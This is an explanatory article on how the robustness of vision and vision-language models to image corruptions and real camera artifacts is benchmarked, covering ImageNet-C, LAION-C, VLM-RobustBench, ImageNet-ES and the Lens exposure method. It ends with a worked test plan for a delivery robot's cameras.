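For years the standard test was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
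| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The list includes compression but omits rolling shutter, HDR merging and panorama stitching. The elastic transformation stretches small regions, a little like rolling-shutter wobble, but doesn't follow the sensor's rows. A single finished photograph also lacks the second frame that software would need to make a realistic ghost or duplicate.

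The score compares each model with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. For each corruption,

corruption error = model's total error over five severities / AlexNet's total error over five severities

The mean corruption error averages a model's error over the 15 corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7. A second version first subtracts each model's error on clean images, to measure how much accuracy the model loses when images are corrupted.

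The two versions can rank networks differently. Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 44 percent on clean images and 75 percent on noisy ones, and a newer network's is 24 and 57 percent. The newer network's corruption error is 57 / 75, or 76 percent. Its relative error is (57 − 24) / (75 − 44), or 106 percent. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern between AlexNet and the ResNets, which did better on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

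The paper defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often they occur in the real world, but its score gives all 15 corruptions the same weight. Frost therefore counts as much as JPEG compression. A phone app that receives thousands of compressed pictures and hardly any with frost would need different weights.

### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

ImageNet-C measures how well a model handles unfamiliar corruptions only if the model hasn't seen similar ones in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test's corruptions, but the web images used to train later models contain many of the same kinds.

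Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence for this in the LAION-C paper. They searched LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. Modern models' scores on ImageNet-C had also leveled off at a high accuracy. Finally, on a standard measure of the difference between image collections, ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, and their new benchmark was about 70 from it.

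LAION-C uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. The table shows how well one large model recognized the distorted objects before and after training on the same distortions:

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar color | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it with bent vertical line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
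| Glitched | Shifts parts of it sideways and separates the colors | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers parts of it with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The improvement shows that the distortions left enough information to recognize most of the objects. Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The best models matched or beat the best participants on most of the test. These models were far ahead on the last three distortions in the table, but people did better on the strongest vertical lines.

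These results are good evidence that recent models can handle types of image damage that weren't in their training data. But someone choosing a model for a camera mainly needs to know how often it will be wrong, and a model that is accurate on blurred photographs is just as useful if that accuracy comes from training on millions of them.

Familiarity also doesn't guarantee correct answers. CLIP learned from web images, but *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy starting at ImageNet-C's third severity level, and shot noise starting at the fourth. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) blurred 100 images that two small VLMs had both answered questions about correctly, and each model then got three wrong. With so few images, the true loss could be about 1 to 9 percentage points. Some of these errors may occur because the corruption destroyed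 information, which familiarity wouldn't restore.

Success on artificial distortions may not carry over to cameras either. Glitched images have shifted strips, a little like rolling-shutter images, but a model that handles glitches could still misplace the box around a cyclist who appears to lean because of rolling shutter. Stickers hide part of an object, whereas a bad seam can leave a complete, convincing second copy. Li and colleagues did not compare LAION-C scores with errors on such camera artifacts, so the benchmark can't show which model would handle them best.

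### Mild damage and large losses

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models on 49 kinds of image change. It applied 42 at three severities and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, at one, giving 133 versions. The main results cover nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. Most of the figures below come from 869 multiple-choice questions in MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

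The severity of the damage was a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lost. Mild frosted-glass blur cost them 8.1 percentage points on average, while reducing brightness to a tenth cost only 1.6. Enlarging the picture sixfold cost between 26 and 34 points, depending on the model. The averages for the three Qwen3-VL models show how differently the losses can grow:

| Change (mild, medium, strong) | Mild | Medium | Strong |
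|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement (1.5, 3 and 6 times) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| JPEG (quality 80, 50 and 20) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The 1.6-point figure for darkening is somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models alone. The 4.0-point figure can't be right if the paper's counts of changed answers are correct, since only about 3.1 percent of these models' answers changed from right to wrong. Both figures are well below the loss from mild glass blur.

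"Mild" and "strong" are also comparable only within one kind of damage, because Saxena and colleagues chose the settings for each kind separately. Mild glass blur is not necessarily equivalent to mild darkening. Even so, the results show that a change few people would worry about can be one of the most harmful.

The losses from enlargement are hard to explain. Saxena and colleagues attribute them mainly to interpolation, which estimates new pixels between the old ones. But enlarging a picture shouldn't remove any detail, whereas shrinking it to 15 percent of its size does, and that lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 4.9 points. Part of the cause may therefore be how the models or the test software handle very large images.

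The compression studies described earlier tested JPEG qualities of 6 and below or 70 and above, and these results partly fill the gap. At quality 20, the Qwen3-VL models lost 0.3 points and the InternVL3.5 models lost 0.6. Accuracy on general questions therefore seems to hold up at qualities well below that of most photographs, though fine print would probably become unreadable at milder compression. Again, more answers changed than the small average loss suggests. About 1.4 percent of the Qwen3-VL models' answers went from right to wrong at quality 20, so about 1.1 percent must have gone from wrong to right.

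Some of the changes can make the stored answers wrong. Flipping a picture from left to right lowered the score by 6.9 points, but it also changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left. The benchmark kept the questions and answers fixed, so part of the drop may be due to answers that were no longer correct.

The questions in a robustness test also have to depend on the image. Without the images, the models' accuracy fell by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning. One model did slightly better on MMMU-Pro, on average, when the images were damaged. It can't have been using them much, so its score is little evidence of robustness.

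Like ImageNet-C, VLM-RobustBench has no rolling shutter, HDR merging or stitching.

### Photographing the same pictures again

ImageNet-ES, the dataset by Baek and colleagues, tests real exposures instead of software damage. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used automatic exposure and 27 manual combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture. The "best" column shows the manual setting that turned out to work best:

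| Model | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that automatic exposure suits people better than models. That may be true, but automatic exposure also seems to have worked badly in this room. For the first two models, a random manual setting would have been better than automatic exposure, even though some manual settings made the pictures almost unrecognizable. A fixed setting could do so well because every picture came from the same screen, whereas outdoors no single exposure would suit both noon and dusk.

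The dataset also allows a direct test of whether software corruptions prepare a model for real exposures. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with different additions:

| Added to training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple color changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Simple changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Real captures | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real captures and all the software changes | 57.9% | 53.7% |

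AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter training pictures heavily, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost 6 points but slightly lowered it on the real captures. Adding real captures to the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by about 6 points. Those captures came from the same camera, screen and room as the test images, so the gain might be smaller on images from a different camera.

*Measurement Plasticity* found a similar limit in software changes applied after capture. It tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each new photograph by comparing altered versions of it. Adding artificial color and brightness changes lowered the accuracy of all seven on ImageNet-ES. Such changes can't restore detail lost during exposure.

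### The Lens exposure method

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes Lens, a method that chooses a camera's exposure to suit the model rather than people. The camera takes several exposures of a scene, the model classifies each one, and Lens keeps the exposure on which the model is most confident. Lens needs no labels or retraining.

Lens can choose the wrong exposure because it relies on the model's confidence. If the model correctly identifies a dog with 55 percent confidence in one exposure but labels it a cushion with 80 percent confidence in another, Lens picks the second. *Measurement Plasticity* reports that capturing all 27 exposures takes 2.41 seconds, which is long enough for a moving subject to leave the frame. Baek, Han and colleagues therefore also tested smaller sets of exposures, the fastest of which took 0.16 seconds.

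Pictures on a screen produce their own light, so a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses printed pictures. It has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 prints under six lighting conditions. Lens did much better than automatic exposure on both datasets.

### The 2026 re-examination of Lens

A study from November 2026 found that this advantage may depend on how the team photographed the prints. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the 1,000 pictures again. They photographed them in four setups that varied the size of the print and the zoom of the camera, and also photographed a few real objects. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 model configurations. "Best in hindsight" picks the most favorable manual exposure for each picture and model:

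| Images | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES Diverse images | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 97.9% |

Lens beat automatic exposure by almost 21 points on the released images but did worse by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all four new setups. Print size had a larger effect than the choice of method. With the same pictures, lights and camera, a larger print raised the accuracy of automatic exposure from 53.9 to 86.3 percent. A model's accuracy on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on print quality.

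The study is too small to show that automatic exposure is better. Twenty prints under five light levels give each model 100 cases per setup, so a gap of one percentage point is a single case. The real-object test, which used scaled replicas of a dog, two cars and a frog under three lighting conditions, is even smaller, with 12 cases per model. The 11-point gap there is an average of 1.3 cases per model.

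The averages also combine models that Lens affected differently. With large prints, the three ResNet versions and the smaller of two EfficientNets gained 2 to 9 points from Lens, while most other models lost accuracy. Lens may still be useful for some older or smaller models.

Yuan and colleagues couldn't determine why the released images gave such a different result. The automatic exposures among them look dark and blurry. One possible cause is metering, the way a camera measures light to choose an exposure. Suppose a picture covers 5 percent of the frame and the white page around it reflects four times as much light. If the camera aims for an average brightness of 100, the page comes out at about 104 and the picture at about 26, which is far too dark.

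But the first new setup also had a small picture on a white page, and automatic exposure did almost twice as well there. Metering can explain the difference only if the two cameras measured the light differently. Print quality, lighting and the cameras' processing could also have contributed. The full details of the original setup are not public, so Yuan and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the published description and the images.

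Better exposure control could still help. Choosing the best exposure for each case in hindsight gave the right answer 79 to 96 percent of the time in the new setups, well above both methods. These figures are somewhat inflated because a model with 27 attempts will sometimes be right by luck.

### Predicting which photographs will fail

Staging real photographs is slow, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth taking. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (September 2026), Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested whether software corruptions can predict this, using 44 classifiers and the original pictures behind ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse.

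They made 18 damaged versions of each picture, using nine corruptions at two severities. For every picture that a classifier got right when undamaged, they calculated

robustness score = average probability of the correct label over the 18 damaged versions

The pictures with the lowest scores counted as the riskiest. Wei and colleagues then checked how many of the classifier's failures on the real recaptures were among the riskiest 20 percent:

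| Ranking method | Failures found, screen | Failures found, prints |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| Low confidence on the undamaged picture | 58% | 36% |
| 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| 18 software corruptions | 67% | 45% |

Suppose a classifier gets 400 pictures right but would fail on 60 of them if they were displayed on a screen and photographed again. Testing 80 pictures at random would find about 12 of these failures. Testing the 80 with the lowest confidence would find about 35, and testing the 80 with the lowest robustness scores would find about 40. The model's ordinary confidence therefore provides most of the benefit without any corruptions.

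When Wei and colleagues swapped scores between pictures of the same class, the ranking became only slightly better than chance, so the scores do contain information about individual pictures. The ranking works only for moderate damage. The figures above are for exposure settings that left the classifiers at least 40 percent accurate on average. On the most extreme print captures, the ranking was close to chance, probably because the classifiers failed on almost every picture.

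The print results come from the same released images that Yuan and colleagues questioned, so a better printing process might change the 45 percent figure. The method also needs the correct label and a clean version of each picture, so it can help plan a test but can't warn a user about a new photograph.

### Does synthetic robustness carry over?

These results seem to conflict with earlier evidence. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that a model's robustness to software changes was at most a weak predictor of its robustness to natural shifts in unmodified images. Only more diverse training data helped with several natural shifts. Wei and colleagues cite three studies from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that robustness to software changes transfers unevenly to natural shifts.

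Both findings can be true because Taori and colleagues asked which model is more robust, while Wei and colleagues asked which pictures a given model is likely to get wrong. Suppose software blur reduces model A to 80 percent accuracy and model B to 70, but a real camera reduces A to 65 and B to 75. Someone choosing by the blur test would pick A, which is less accurate with the real camera. But most of the pictures A gets wrong after blurring could still be ones it gets wrong with the real camera, because either kind of damage may be enough to make it misclassify a picture it barely recognizes.

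Wei and colleagues also tried to predict each model's overall accuracy on real captures from its responses to corruptions, but the benefit depended on the measure and the comparison. The AugMix results on ImageNet-ES are another reason not to rank models by software tests alone. For now, the evidence supports using software corruptions to decide what to photograph, then choosing the model by testing on real photographs.

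None of these studies covers ghosts, seams or rolling-shutter distortion. A model that is robust to noise and blur may not be especially robust to a pedestrian duplicated by ghosting, so the ranking would have to be checked again for each artifact.

### A test plan for one camera system

Suppose a company builds a sidewalk delivery robot that has to detect people and read traffic lights. Each of its two rolling-shutter cameras merges a short and a long exposure. Software stitches the two views together and compresses the result for a model on a remote server. The rolling shutter, exposure merging, stitching and compression can each affect the images the model receives.

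The first step is to list what could go wrong. CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, is a useful model. It adapts a method that chemical engineers use to find hazards in a plant. A team goes through the system part by part, from the light source to the algorithm, and applies guide words such as "no", "part of" and "as well as" to each. For the robot, the list could begin like this:

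| Part | Guide word | Possible failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | No | The exposure falls between the lamp's pulses | The light is red |
| Row readout | Other than | A passing cyclist leans | One cyclist, in the right place |
| HDR merging | As well as | A pedestrian has a ghost | One pedestrian |
| Stitching | Part of | A seam removes half a pedestrian | One pedestrian |
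| Video compression | Late | A trace of a departed car remains | No car |

The team can then simulate each failure from raw frames. A high-speed camera that takes 1,000 frames a second captures 33 frames during a readout of 1/30 second. The team can build rolling-shutter images from these frames, as *Let's Roll* did from rendered ones, and add frames together to imitate a longer exposure. A cyclist at 8 meters per second moves 8 millimeters between frames, so the imitation is fairly smooth. The robot's own software should then merge, stitch and compress the frames. Switching on one mechanism at a time shows which causes a failure.

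Adding a ghost to a finished picture would give the wrong result. In the earlier merging example, a wall at 100 and a coat at 20 gave a ghost at 60. If tone mapping has already replaced each value with its square root, averaging the finished pixels gives (10 + 4.5) / 2, or about 7.2, which corresponds to an original value of 52 instead of 60. More importantly, the added ghost would bypass the robot's deghosting software, which might have removed it. The test could report failures that the robot doesn't have and miss others that deghosting causes.

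Next, the team stages real scenes in pairs that differ in one respect. A mannequin on a motorized rail can repeat a movement with HDR merging on and off, or cross the seam in one run and avoid it in the next. The results of Yuan and colleagues support using real objects, more than one location and more than one camera, and recording details such as distance and metering.

Staging is expensive, so the simulations can help choose which scenes to stage. Suppose the model handles 1,000 clean scenes correctly but would fail on 90 of them in reality. If the ranking works as well as it did for mild screen captures, staging the riskiest 200 would reveal about 60 failures, compared with 18 for a random 200. The resulting 30 percent failure rate would be far above the true 9 percent because the team chose the riskiest scenes.

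To estimate the overall rate, the team also has to stage a random sample of the other 800 scenes. If 4 out of 100 fail, the estimate is

(60 + 800 × 0.04) / 1,000 = 9.2 percent

The random sample also reveals failures that the ranking didn't predict. If it finds many, the simulations are missing something important.

The team should recheck the labels before counting failures. The robot needs scene labels, so labelers should see the source frames and treat both images in a pair the same way. If an exposure missed a red light, the label should still be "red", with a note that the frame doesn't show it.

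Suppose the team ends up with 1,000 pairs and gets these results:

| Mechanism | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling shutter | 400 | 4 | 4 | 0.0 points |
| HDR merging | 300 | 9 | 6 | −1.0 points |
| Stitching | 100 | 20 | 2 | −18.0 points |
| Compression | 200 | 7 | 13 | +3.0 points |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 25 | −1.5 points |

Average accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, but 65 answers changed between right and wrong, and stitching introduced errors in a fifth of its scenes. The 9-to-6 split for HDR merging could be chance, but the 20-to-2 split for stitching almost certainly isn't. The report should therefore give the changes in both directions for each mechanism, along with the worst individual cases. To estimate how many errors the robot will make in use, the team would also need to know how often each artifact occurs on its routes.

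A drop in confidence can matter even when the model's answer doesn't change. Suppose the robot acts on a detection only if the model is at least 80 percent confident, and a ghost lowers the model's confidence in a real pedestrian from 90 to 60 percent. The robot then ignores the pedestrian, although the model's accuracy is unchanged. Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the paired results for each image because separate totals can't always reveal such cases.

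The team should decide before the test which failures would stop the robot's release and how many scenes it needs to rule them out. If a mechanism causes no failures in 300 independent scenes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. For missed pedestrians, that is far too high, so the team would need many more scenes or a second sensor that doesn't share the camera's artifacts.
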